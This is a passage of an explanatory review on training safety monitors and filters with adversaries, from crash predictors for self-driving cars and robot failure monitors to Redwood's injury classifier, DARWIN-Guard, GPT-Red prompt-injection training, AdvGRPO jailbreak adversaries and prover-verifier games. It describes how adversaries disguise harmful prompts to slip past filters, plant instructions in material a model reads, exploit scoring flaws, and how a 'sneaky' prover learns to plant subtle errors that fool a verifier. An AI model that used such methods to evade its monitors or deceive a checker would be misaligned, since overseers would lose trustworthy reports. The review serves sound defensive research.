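The crash count also doesn't measure unnecessary braking. In a separate test of the predictions, false alarms made up 1.7% of cases for one network and 1.2% for the other, but half of the drives in that test ended in a crash. Zhang and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for ordinary traffic. Since the monitor checks for danger four times a second, a 1% rate would mean an emergency stop about every 25 seconds.

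### When the driver improves

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested their monitor on the same version of Apollo, although Baidu had already released several others. Simulations by Terrosi and colleagues show why the version matters. The monitor's performance in default traffic varied across all five versions of the driver, but it did not decline steadily.

| Version of the driver | Crashes per km without the monitor | Detection rate | Crashes prevented per km |
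|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.17 |

Between the first and second versions, the crash rate almost halved and the detection rate stayed the same. The third version drove worse than the second, yet the monitor caught a smaller share of its crashes. The largest drop in detection came with the fifth version, which was the last and best. So a better driver doesn't always make the monitor less effective. The monitor made every version safer, but nobody could have predicted its detection rate for the fifth version from the first two.

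Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the driver and monitor together every time the driver changes. This takes much more test driving than measuring the detection rate once and remeasuring only the driver's crash rate after each update.

They mention a further risk that their simulation left out. A driver might learn bold manoeuvres that it can complete safely but that make the monitor brake hard, which could cause a rear-end crash. They also ask whether training the driver on the monitor's alarms would make the fall in detection worse.

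Their monitor was a fixed rule. Developers can retrain a learned monitor such as D2MON on each new version's crashes, but a version that drives better crashes less often and so provides fewer training examples. AV-FUZZER already needed more than an hour to find each crash when testing Apollo.

### Reckless drivers as sparring partners

Researchers more often use reckless drivers to test or improve another driver than to train a monitor. Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, trained two cars together in a simulator. One had to follow a 1.4 km route without colliding. The other started somewhere ahead, facing it, and earned a reward for hitting it.

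Getting the second car to attack in useful ways took careful reward design. The reward included a bonus for hitting the first car, a penalty for hitting anything else, and smaller terms for speed and closeness to the target. It also had terms for staying near a planned route, heading for the first car's starting point and not steering too sharply. Without those last three, the attacker learned to drive in circles at full speed in the middle of the road, blocking the other car's way. It hit its target often but in the same way each time, so the monitor's training data would have been less diverse, as Gupta and colleagues point out.

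Gupta and colleagues report that the car trained with an attacker reached its destination more often and drove further before failing than one trained alone, and that it drove no worse on an empty road. They also describe earlier work in which the adversary and the ordinary driver took turns controlling the same car, so that the driver learned to recover from the adversary's actions. In both cases, the useful product is a better driver. The same recordings could train a monitor, but the researchers didn't build one.

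Adversarial traffic can also speed up testing. Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments (*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). They removed the uneventful parts of the training data, so the network learned only from moments that affect safety. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by this simulated traffic. They could estimate the crash rate in normal traffic 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary test driving by weighting the results with importance sampling.

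### The driver's own mistakes

In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) also tried to improve the driver, but without an adversary. Their driver is a model that plans the next four seconds from a camera image, the car's speed and its recent path. They ran it on its training scenes in a simulator and collected the plans that led to an at-fault collision or took the car off the road. They prefer these failures to artificial ones because these are mistakes the driver currently makes.

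For each failure, a program uses the simulator's records to identify what went wrong and when. It then searches a collection of human driving paths for a safe one close to the failed path. The model learns to produce the diagnosis and the corrected path. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewards safe driving first and progress second.

The driver's score on a standard benchmark rose from 87.7 to 91.7 out of 100. Most of that gain came from the reinforcement learning, since the score was 91.2 with the same reinforcement learning but no correction stage. The correction stage had a clearer effect on safety, raising the score for avoiding collisions from 97.8 to 98.7, though it reduced progress somewhat. Sun and colleagues argue for using the driver's own failures, but they didn't train a version on artificial failures to test whether the driver's own work better.

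Their approach was practical because the driver failed often. Before the correction stage, it collided or left the road in roughly 4% to 6% of the test scenes. The researchers assembled 32,650 training examples. They discarded collisions if they couldn't locate the other object in the camera image, so a monitor trained on the remaining examples would have learned little about collisions with things outside the camera's view.

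### Reading a robot's plans

Robots that handle objects also fail often enough in normal operation to provide examples for training a monitor. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on successful and failed runs of the policies it would watch, using 50 runs per task, each labelled with its outcome. They did not use a reckless policy. A failure here means that the robot didn't complete its task, such as picking up a carton, and is usually less serious than a crash.

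Most of the policies plan a short sequence of actions at a time, called a chunk. The robot carries out the first few actions and then plans again, so consecutive chunks overlap. ActProbe uses only two numbers from these plans. One is the size of the commands in the current chunk, since large corrections often come before a failure. The other measures how much the policy has changed its mind about the same moments:

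$$\text{TCE}_t=\frac{1}{(H-s)D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\left\lVert a_{t+i\mid t-s}-a_{t+i\mid t}\right\rVert^2$$

Here, a with the subscript t+i | t is the action planned at time t for time t+i. H is the length of a chunk, s is the number of actions the robot carries out before the policy plans again, and D is the number of values in each action. The score rises if the robot plans to move its hand left at some point in the task and, a moment later, plans to move it right at that same point. A small recurrent network combines the two numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task, and outputs a probability of failure.

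Every step of a failed run is labeled "failure", including early steps before anything had gone wrong. As with other outcome labels, this trains the network to estimate the probability that the run will fail, which is the right target for an early warning.

### Learning only from success

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor called FIPER without any examples of failure. They argue that staging failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that robots can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of them all. FIPER raises an alarm when a robot is in an unfamiliar situation and its policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

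The researchers measure unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second learns to produce the same numbers, training only on observations from successful runs. The two outputs are close for familiar observations and tend to differ more for unfamiliar ones.

The policy generates many plans for the same observation, and their *entropy*, which is high when the plans are scattered, serves as the measure of uncertainty. The average distance between plans would be misleading on its own, because it is also large when half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though the policy may be able to do both reliably. The entropy stays fairly low in that case because the plans fall into two tight groups.

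FIPER adds up each of its two scores over recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that here uses the scores from successful runs. They used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two tasks with real robots. For a new run under the same conditions, the method guarantees that the chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, but it does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will detect.

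The version of FIPER with the best overall results detected 91% of failures and raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs, but it uses a type of threshold that the guarantee doesn't cover. With a type that the guarantee covers, FIPER detected 72% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 16%. That rate is still above the limits of 1% to 10% that the researchers had set. One likely reason is that the tests included unfamiliar conditions, to which the guarantee doesn't apply.

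The researchers created those conditions to make the robots fail, by changing the size of blocks, moving targets, and twisting a rope so that it would bend differently. So FIPER learns without staged failures, but its evaluation depended on them. Römer and colleagues also chose the type of threshold and the number of recent steps to add up based on which settings gave the best results across the test tasks. They did the same for the rival methods, so the comparison is fair, but someone with no failures couldn't have chosen the settings this way.

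*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also describes monitoring methods that use no failure data. They look for inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress on the task.

### How much the failures help

The accuracy figures for FailureNet, D2MON and FIPER can't be ranked against each other because the monitors have different tasks, their false alarm rates differ or are unknown, and each test had its own mix of failures. ActProbe and FIPER can be compared because Huang and colleagues ran both on the same simulated household tasks with the same robot policy. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, over the first quarter of each run.

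| | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe, trained on failures and successes | 0.697 | 0.721 |
| FIPER, trained on successes | 0.670 | 0.710 |
| Disagreement between sampled plans, no training | 0.611 | 0.684 |

ActProbe outperformed FIPER by only 0.027 on familiar tasks and 0.011 on new ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures, because the two monitors also use different signals. The FIPER figures come from Huang and colleagues' own reproduction of the method, which its designers had tested only on policies trained for a single task. Still, if examples of failure were essential for this kind of monitor, the gap should have been much wider. ActProbe was also trained on the policy's own failures, which should be more useful than those of a deliberately reckless policy.

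Huang and colleagues also trained ActProbe on one robot policy and applied it to another without retraining. Across six categories of task, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. Some signs of failure therefore carry over between policies, though in the worst category the monitor did little better than guessing. Neither policy was reckless, so a monitor trained on the failures of a deliberately reckless policy could transfer less well.

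The move from simulation to a real robot was harder. The researchers tested the monitor they had trained on a simulated arm on a humanoid robot doing two new tasks. It was right on 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a toy pear and 5 of 12 attempts to pick up a milk carton. The two rival monitors were right on between 0 and 3 out of 12. But on any 12 attempts, the better of two trivial monitors, one that always raises an alarm and one that never does, will be right at least six times.

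## Text filters trained on errors that an adversary finds

In the driving experiments, the adversary tried to make a vehicle fail. A text filter can be attacked more directly, because anyone who can enter a passage can see at once whether the filter flags it. The adversary can therefore search for the filter's own mistakes without needing the filtered system to fail, and the developers can add those mistakes to the training data. But the search may find passages that the system would never have written.

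### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, tried this at Paul Christiano's suggestion, as a small test of his red-team idea. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's attempt to build a system that continues stories without injuring any characters. A language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A classifier then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury, which means anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model writes another, up to 100 times. A failure is a sentence that introduces an injury and gets past the classifier.

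The researchers chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training, though no program can check for them reliably. Injuries are rare in the stories, so the researchers used keyword rules to find more of them for the first training set, for example by looking for "sliced" near a sword but not near bread. Contractors then labeled the set's 166,210 passages, about 10% of which contained a new injury.

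The researchers then ran three rounds of adversarial training. In each round, they collected passages that the current classifier wrongly accepted, had people label them, and trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

1. Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This added 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. This added 12,514.
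3. Contractors rewrote injurious passages with the help of an editing tool that suggested changes. This added 4,904.

The researchers removed an ordinary example for every adversarial one they added, so all the classifiers they compared had trained on the same number of passages. Any difference between the classifiers therefore came from the kind of data, not the amount.

The final threshold was about 0.2%, much stricter than 5%. The researchers lowered it as far as they could without readers noticing a loss of quality. At that setting, the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. Readers who compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones still preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

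A false alarm rate of 25% would be too high for most monitors. In the test set of ordinary text, where 2.4% of passages contained an injury, only about one alarm in 11 was real. The rate was tolerable here because a false alarm only meant another attempt at the sentence. A car, however, can't discard a manoeuvre and try another.

### What the training changed

The table compares the classifier before and after the three rounds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

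| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Filtered sentences that contain an injury | 0.003% (0–0.007%) | 0.002% (0–0.006%) |
| False alarm rate on ordinary text | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Minutes to find an error, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes to find an error, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

The first column shows that two measures of the same filter can differ widely. Someone reading the baseline system's output at random would have to read about 33,000 sentences to find one injury, but a contractor trying to fool the classifier needed 13 minutes to do so.

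Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a passage that fooled the classifier. For this comparison, the researchers assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without saying which it was, and had other people confirm that the passages described injuries. Later classifiers also caught most of the passages that had fooled earlier ones. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that they exploited old weaknesses and that training had created few new ones. Ziegler and colleagues kept the data from earlier rounds throughout, and there was no sign of the cycling that can happen when each round's data replaces the last.

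Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text, but with only two misses in 100,033 passages, the test could hardly have detected one. A classifier that halved the failure rate would be expected to miss one injury instead of two, and chance alone could easily produce that difference. The strict threshold had already cut the share of sentences with an injury from 2.4% to 0.003% before adversarial training began.

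The errors also seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten passages for each classifier without knowing which classifier they had fooled. The worst passage that fooled the baseline implied that a character had lost his only hand, while the worst that fooled the final classifier implied only that a character's father had died. But ten passages per classifier and one rater are weak evidence, and when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more serious failures than the contractors had.

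### The correction

In September 2022 the paper's lead author, Daniel Ziegler, published a much less favourable account under the username dmz (dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*). He wrote that the team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and that it fell well short. He said the training had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated glaring errors, and that the tone of the first announcement had been too positive.

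A colleague found a glaring error after about 40 minutes with the tool. The passage described a character whose eyes explode and who dies instantly. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, which was low enough for the passage to pass the filter.

One explanation is that the contractors were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they drifted towards passages where it was debatable whether anyone had been hurt. Two people labeling the same passage disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary text but on 10% of the adversarial test passages. The classifier had therefore trained on thousands of borderline cases and few obvious ones. A reward for crashes that set off no alarm could likewise push a reckless driver towards scrapes that barely count as collisions.

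dmz suspects that much of the apparent gain, a doubling of the search time, came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' rewrites. Of the rewrites made with the tool, 62% contained an injury, compared with 10% of the first training set. Signs of editing were therefore good evidence of injury, and a classifier could use them without understanding the passage. Source labels have this weakness, and outcome labels can have it too if the adversary's examples are mostly failures.

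A follow-up test fits this suspicion. When the researchers raised the threshold to 50%, the classifier accepted more than 99% of a fresh set of rewrites, although most of the rewrites it had trained on were injurious. It had evidently not learned to classify them as injurious. But with a threshold near 0.2%, it could flag rewrites merely because it gave edited text a slightly higher score.

dmz thinks that more frequent retraining would have helped. The researchers updated the classifier only once while they were collecting rewrites with the tool, and many contractors found a simple tactic and repeated it. Retraining after each small batch would have closed off those tactics sooner. It would also have made recognisably edited passages useless to the contractors, who would have had to write passages that looked ordinary.

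The classifier was also small, with 304 million parameters, and probably made some of its errors because it misunderstood the text. In a comment on the post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also misjudged the exploding eyes when asked directly, but got the passage right when told to work through it step by step. A member of the Redwood team replied that the passage had been built to fool a different model. The relevant measure is how long it would take to find a passage that fools GPT-3, and nobody had tried to find one.

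### Who decides what counts as an error?

Redwood also tried to replace the contractors with a language model trained to write passages that the classifier would get wrong, the text equivalent of a reckless driver. This didn't work because the reward depended on whether a passage really contained an injury, and no program could check that. Ziegler and colleagues point out that if a language model could judge this better than the classifier, the developers would do better to use it as the classifier.

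The researchers tried to get around this by training two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarding the language model when the two disagreed. If one scores a passage at 90% and the other at 10%, at least one is badly wrong. But disagreement alone doesn't show which, and the mistake was often a false alarm on a harmless passage instead of a missed injury. The language model's passages were also too similar. The researchers dropped the approach early and didn't measure its failure rigorously.

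Automated adversaries have become much more successful since then, partly because their designers found better ways to decide what counts as an error. One way is to start from text whose label is known and change only its wording.

### Disguising harmless prompts too

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this approach to train DARWIN-Guard, a filter that decides whether the prompts people send to a language model are harmful. An automated adversary rewrites each training prompt to make the current filter misjudge it, while trying to preserve what the prompt asks for. The rewritten prompt keeps the original's label, so nobody has to label it again. If the rewriting changes the meaning, however, the label is wrong and the filter is still trained on it.

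The adversary rewrites harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If it disguised only the harmful prompts in a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless ones, every disguised prompt would be harmful, and a filter could score perfectly on them by flagging any odd wording. If it disguises both groups, half of the disguised prompts are harmless, so the filter can't identify the harmful ones by odd wording alone. Disguising both groups therefore targets the shortcut that dmz suspected in Redwood's classifier. It may not remove the shortcut completely, because the disguises that work best on harmful prompts could still look different from those that work best on harmless ones.

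For each prompt x with label y, the adversary makes a limited number of attempts. It stops at the first rewriting that the filter misjudges, or keeps the last one if none succeeds. Calling the rewritten prompt x̃, the filter G then trains to minimise

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(G(\tilde{x}),y\big)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(G(x),y\big)\right],$$

where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gives to the correct label. Suppose the filter gives a harmful prompt a 90% chance of being harmful as first written, but only 10% once it is disguised. The two losses are 0.1 and 2.3, so the disguised version has by far the larger influence on training. The second term keeps the filter accurate on plain text, and Qi and colleagues weight the two equally by setting λ to 1.

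They trained versions without the harmless prompts to test how much those prompts mattered. The table gives false alarm rates on PIQA, a set of everyday questions about the physical world, and on JBB-Benign, a set of harmless prompts that tests whether a filter blocks too much.

| Training | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts, both disguised | 1.2% | 20% |
| Harmless prompts left undisguised | 18.5% | 41% |
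| No harmless prompts | 41.8% | 75% |

Disguising the harmless prompts made a large difference on PIQA, even though its questions are plainly worded. A filter that had seen disguises only on harmful prompts became more likely to flag ordinary text too. The two reduced versions also detected more of the harmful prompts, which the researchers attributed to a general tendency to flag prompts. Comparing the versions at the same false alarm rate would show how much of the benefit came from better separating harmful prompts from harmless ones and how much from a more lenient threshold.

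### How well it does on unfamiliar prompts

DARWIN-Guard detected an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public collections, with results for single collections ranging from 87.6% to 100%. The best existing filter in the comparison averaged 89.0%, and Qwen3Guard, the filter that Qi and colleagues started from, averaged 84.7%. DARWIN-Guard's false alarm rate was close to zero on average over six collections of ordinary harmless prompts. The rate was higher on two sets of prompts chosen to provoke false alarms, at 2.4% on one and 20% on the other, JBB-Benign, as shown in the table. The best existing filter's rates on those sets were 6% and 41%.

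These collections are fixed, so they don't measure how well a filter works against an adversary that responds to it. Qwen3Guard detected 98.2% of the original harmful prompts in HarmBench, one of the nine collections. But the automated adversary, allowed up to 60 attempts at each prompt, got 99.7% of them past the same filter.

DARWIN-Guard's limits show more clearly in tests on kinds of disguise that the researchers excluded from its training. These disguises succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the filter and 26% of the time against the final version, so training on some kinds of disguise gave partial protection against others. The success rate of a new kind of disguise in the real world could be higher or lower, depending on how much it resembles the ones in training.

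DARWIN-Guard rates only the prompt, before the language model answers, much as the predictor that Uesato and colleagues built rates a starting position before the agent acts. Redwood's classifier, by contrast, judged the output itself. DARWIN-Guard's 95% detection rate is for harmful requests. The rate for harmful answers could be quite different, because the language model would refuse some of the harmful prompts that the filter misses and can give a harmful answer to an innocent prompt.

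### Does the adversary need to keep learning?

Qi and colleagues also compared several training schedules, giving each the same budget and number of examples. The adversary works from a library of rewriting strategies, which can stay fixed or grow during training.

| How the adversary produced the training prompts | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| All at once, before training began | 89.6% |
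| During training, from a fixed library of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| During training, from a fixed library of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| During training, from a growing library that ignored the filter's responses | 91.7% |
| During training, from a growing library that adapted to the filter | 95.0% |

The first row is the frozen reckless policy, and the last is alternating training. Although the frozen adversary had the full library of 200 strategies from the end of the process, the filter trained on its prompts missed about twice as many harmful prompts as the filter trained in alternation. Aiming the same 200 strategies at the filter as it changed closed about half of that gap, and letting the library grow in response to the filter closed the rest.

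Two other studies from 2026 examine the same question with much larger adversaries. Both train the answering language model to resist manipulation, rather than training a separate monitor. Their results are relevant to how to run the contest between the adversary and the model, but they don't include detection rates.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained an adversary to find *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its task. The adversary earned a reward when its injections worked, and the defending models earned one for ignoring them and finishing the original task. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models.

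In smaller controlled experiments, the researchers compared training against a learning adversary with training against two frozen ones, one of which could try out its attacks on the defender and refine them. Defenders trained against the learning adversary improved fastest and ended up the most robust. The adversary's success rate rose and fell during training, because each time the defender learned to resist one approach, the adversary found another. Later versions of the adversary were better than earlier ones at beating almost every version of the defender, old or new, which suggests that the two sides weren't just going in circles and forgetting what they had learned.

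OpenAI then used the adversary's attacks to train its GPT-5.6 model. Part of this work tested whether training on weak attacks protects against strong ones, a question dmz had left open. OpenAI ranked a set of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back whole datasets and one type of task, software development, from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best. So the protection extends to stronger attacks, though far from completely. OpenAI was measuring its own model, and most of the attacks came from the adversary the model had trained with.

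### Stronger adversaries

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, ran a smaller contest at Microsoft with a method called AdvGRPO. The adversary tries to get harmful answers out of a defender, and another language model scores the results. The adversary and defender take turns training, with ten updates each.

They first tested several models whose safety training had been undone, to see whether an adversary also needs to be trained to attack. One of these, with 14 billion parameters, got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on about a quarter of the HarmBench requests with a single prompt. A model of the same size and family that had been trained to attack succeeded on 79.5%. So a developer who wants to collect failures can't just remove a model's safety training, because the model also has to learn where the other system is weak.

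Next they trained the same defender against adversaries of two sizes. The first four columns of the table give the share of harmful prompts that succeeded against the trained defender on four test sets. The last column gives the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts resembling harmful ones that the defender refused.

| Adversary in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts refused |
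|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 0.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 11.2% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a more capable adversary produces a more robust defender. The defender trained against the larger adversary had the lower attack success rate in all four tests, but it also refused more than twice as many harmless prompts, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more often in general. The differences on DAN and WildGuardTest are also too small to mean much. When the researchers repeated their full method three times, the success rate on DAN varied with a standard deviation of almost six percentage points. An earlier method with a 7-billion-parameter adversary had reduced the success rate on DAN to 10.3%, which suggests that other training choices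 matter at least as much as the adversary's size.

There is a clearer reason to avoid a weak adversary. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm reinforces each attempt according to

$$\hat{A}=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where r is that attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If a feeble adversary never succeeds, all of the defender's attempts earn the same reward. Nothing then distinguishes a good response from a lucky one, so the algorithm sets Â to zero and the defender learns nothing from the group. This is the shortage of failures again, in a different form.

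The researchers normally trained the adversary on its own for a while before training it against the defender. When they skipped this step, the defender quickly began to beat the adversary and ended up less robust. The average success rate of harmful prompts rose from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak and from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench. The size of the WildJailbreak effect is uncertain because the results without this step had a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs.

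### More varied adversaries

A strong adversary can still train a defender poorly if it keeps using the same attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their adversary settled on a narrow set of approaches as training continued. They think this may be why the defender improved so much less on DAN, a collection of prompts in a different style. They tried two existing remedies that encourage a model to vary its wording. One helped slightly but was hard to adjust, and the other left the adversary's main strategy unchanged. Because an adversary can phrase the same idea in many ways, they suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording.

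Wallace and colleagues ran into the same problem when their adversary faced only one defender. They had more success with a different remedy, training the adversary against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, so that no single approach would beat them all. In one demonstration with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which shows that the adversary had adapted to each. Adversaries trained against a fixed defender beat that defender well, but they did worse against others and were more likely to rely on a single approach.

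This suggests that someone training a monitor could pit the adversary against several monitors with different weaknesses, so that the training data would cover more kinds of mistake than any one monitor makes. Neither study tried this with monitors, and it would take more compute because each monitor has to be trained and run.

An adversary can also earn its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Wallace and colleagues gave no reward for attacks that changed something a real attacker couldn't control, and used programs and language models to check for this. Their adversaries still often exploited ambiguous rules, where the automatic scoring counted a violation that a person might not. Redwood's contractors had similarly exploited borderline injuries. Both sets of adversaries found cases where the definition of failure was unclear, which are poor examples for teaching a monitor to recognize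 serious failures.

### From a score to an alarm

Filters like these produce a score, and the operator must decide how high it has to be to raise an alarm. This is harder when a filter checks an answer repeatedly as the language model writes it, because each check is another chance for a false alarm.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a simple solution. A separate model, the verifier, estimates at each step how likely the text is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold. To choose the threshold, the operator runs the monitor on n conversations known to be safe and counts k, the number that set off at least one alarm. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

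$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, at most four may set off an alarm. The limit applies to whole conversations, so it already allows for the repeated checks. It holds on average for new conversations of the same kind, and a stricter version holds with a chosen level of confidence.

This kept false alarms under control in the researchers' tests. Like FIPER's thresholds, it sets no limit on misses, and the detection rate depended heavily on the verifier. On the FineHarm dataset, the verifier was a small language model trained on the same dataset to spot harmful text word by word, and the monitor detected nearly all the harmful answers. On a set of longer conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into misbehaving, the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety filter, and the detection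 rate stayed below 80%, even at the higher false alarm limits.

Schirmer and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs a verifier suited to its task. The comparison alone can't establish this, because the conversations differed as well as the verifiers, and the longer ones may have been harder to judge. They did make a controlled comparison on mathematics problems, where the monitor had to detect when a language model was heading for a wrong answer. With a verifier trained to check mathematical steps, the monitor detected more than 90% of the wrong answers at a false alarm limit of about 30%. When they replaced the verifier's score with the language model's own confidence in its words, detection fell to around 50%. The model's confidence takes almost no extra computation to obtain, whereas the verifier is a second model that has to run at every step.

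The threshold also does not protect against an adversary that changes its methods. The false alarm limit depends only on safe conversations, so it can still hold while new disguises get past the verifier.

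## Checkers trained against models that argue for wrong answers

Redwood's researchers couldn't replace their contractors with a language model because no program could check whether a passage described an injury. For school math problems, a program can compare a solution's final answer with the known one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used such problems to train a checker against a language model that argues for wrong answers (*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, 2024). They also wanted to make a strong model's reasoning *legible*, meaning easy for a weaker reader to check.

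### One model in two roles

The *prover* is a language model that writes a step-by-step solution and a final answer. Its prompt randomly assigns it a helpful or a sneaky role. Both roles earn reward for convincing solutions, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. A solution is convincing if the *verifier*, a smaller language model, gives it a high score. The sneaky prover is the reckless policy, and the verifier is the monitor.

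The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family. They trained on grade-school word problems, including 100,000 generated by ChatGPT. The prover trained on one half of the problems and the verifier on the other.

In each round, the verifier starts again from its original weights and trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Half of the solutions are correct. For a problem x with a correct solution z⁺ and a wrong one z⁻, the verifier's loss is

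$$L=-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big)+\lambda V^2,$$

where V is the verifier's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The first term is small when the correct solution scores well above the wrong one, and the second keeps scores close to zero. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which stays fixed until the next round. This is a practical approximation to the minimax game between a monitor and an adversary.

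To calculate the prover's reward, the program takes a group of solutions to one problem and subtracts the group's average score from each score. If the result, V′, is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1.

### A solution with one planted error

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives an example from a later version of the game. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? It lent 3 × 42 = 126 today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168.

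Before training, the sneaky model added yesterday's 42 books twice and answered 210. It also revealed the deception by ending with a statement that the verifier would be convinced. After eight rounds of training, it correctly calculated 42 and 126 but gave 126 as the answer. Its only error was not adding the two numbers.

The table applies the reward that Kirchner and colleagues used to this problem, with invented scores that average zero.

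| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168, clearly explained | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 126, addition left out | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 210, 42 added twice | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 126, garbled explanation | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the sneaky role, only the solution with the missing addition earns a positive reward, so the prover learns to make that kind of error more often. The verifier's loss on the first two solutions, ignoring the λ term, is −log σ(1), or 0.31. If the sneaky prover found a wording that raised the wrong solution's score to 3, the loss would be 1.31, and training on that pair would strongly push the next verifier to score the wrong solution lower.

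Under the flat penalty of −1, a sneaky prover loses less by writing a correct solution that scores slightly above average than by writing an unconvincing wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from their theory, in which a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which equalled the verifier's score for solutions that fitted the role and −2 for all others, but it worked less well.

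The researchers attribute this to differences in style between the two roles. The labels record whether a solution is correct, but most correct solutions come from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the sneaky role. If the roles write differently, the verifier can reduce its loss by recognising the role, as if it had source labels. To test this, the researchers trained a very small classifier to tell the roles apart. With the reward that put the role first, it could do so throughout training. With the other reward, its AUROC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5, no better than guessing, throughout the last round, so by then the verifier could gain little from superficial differences in style.

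### How the verifier changed over the rounds

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new provers that had only the sneaky role. They used three rewards and counted the training steps until an attack succeeded. For two of the rewards, success meant that at least 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and that the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third rewarded only high scores, and success meant that the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

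Over five rounds, attackers generally needed more and more steps to fool the verifier. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

The size of the verifier relative to the prover also affected whether training worked. Results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspect that a very small verifier can't follow the solutions, and that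 a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. But they say poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

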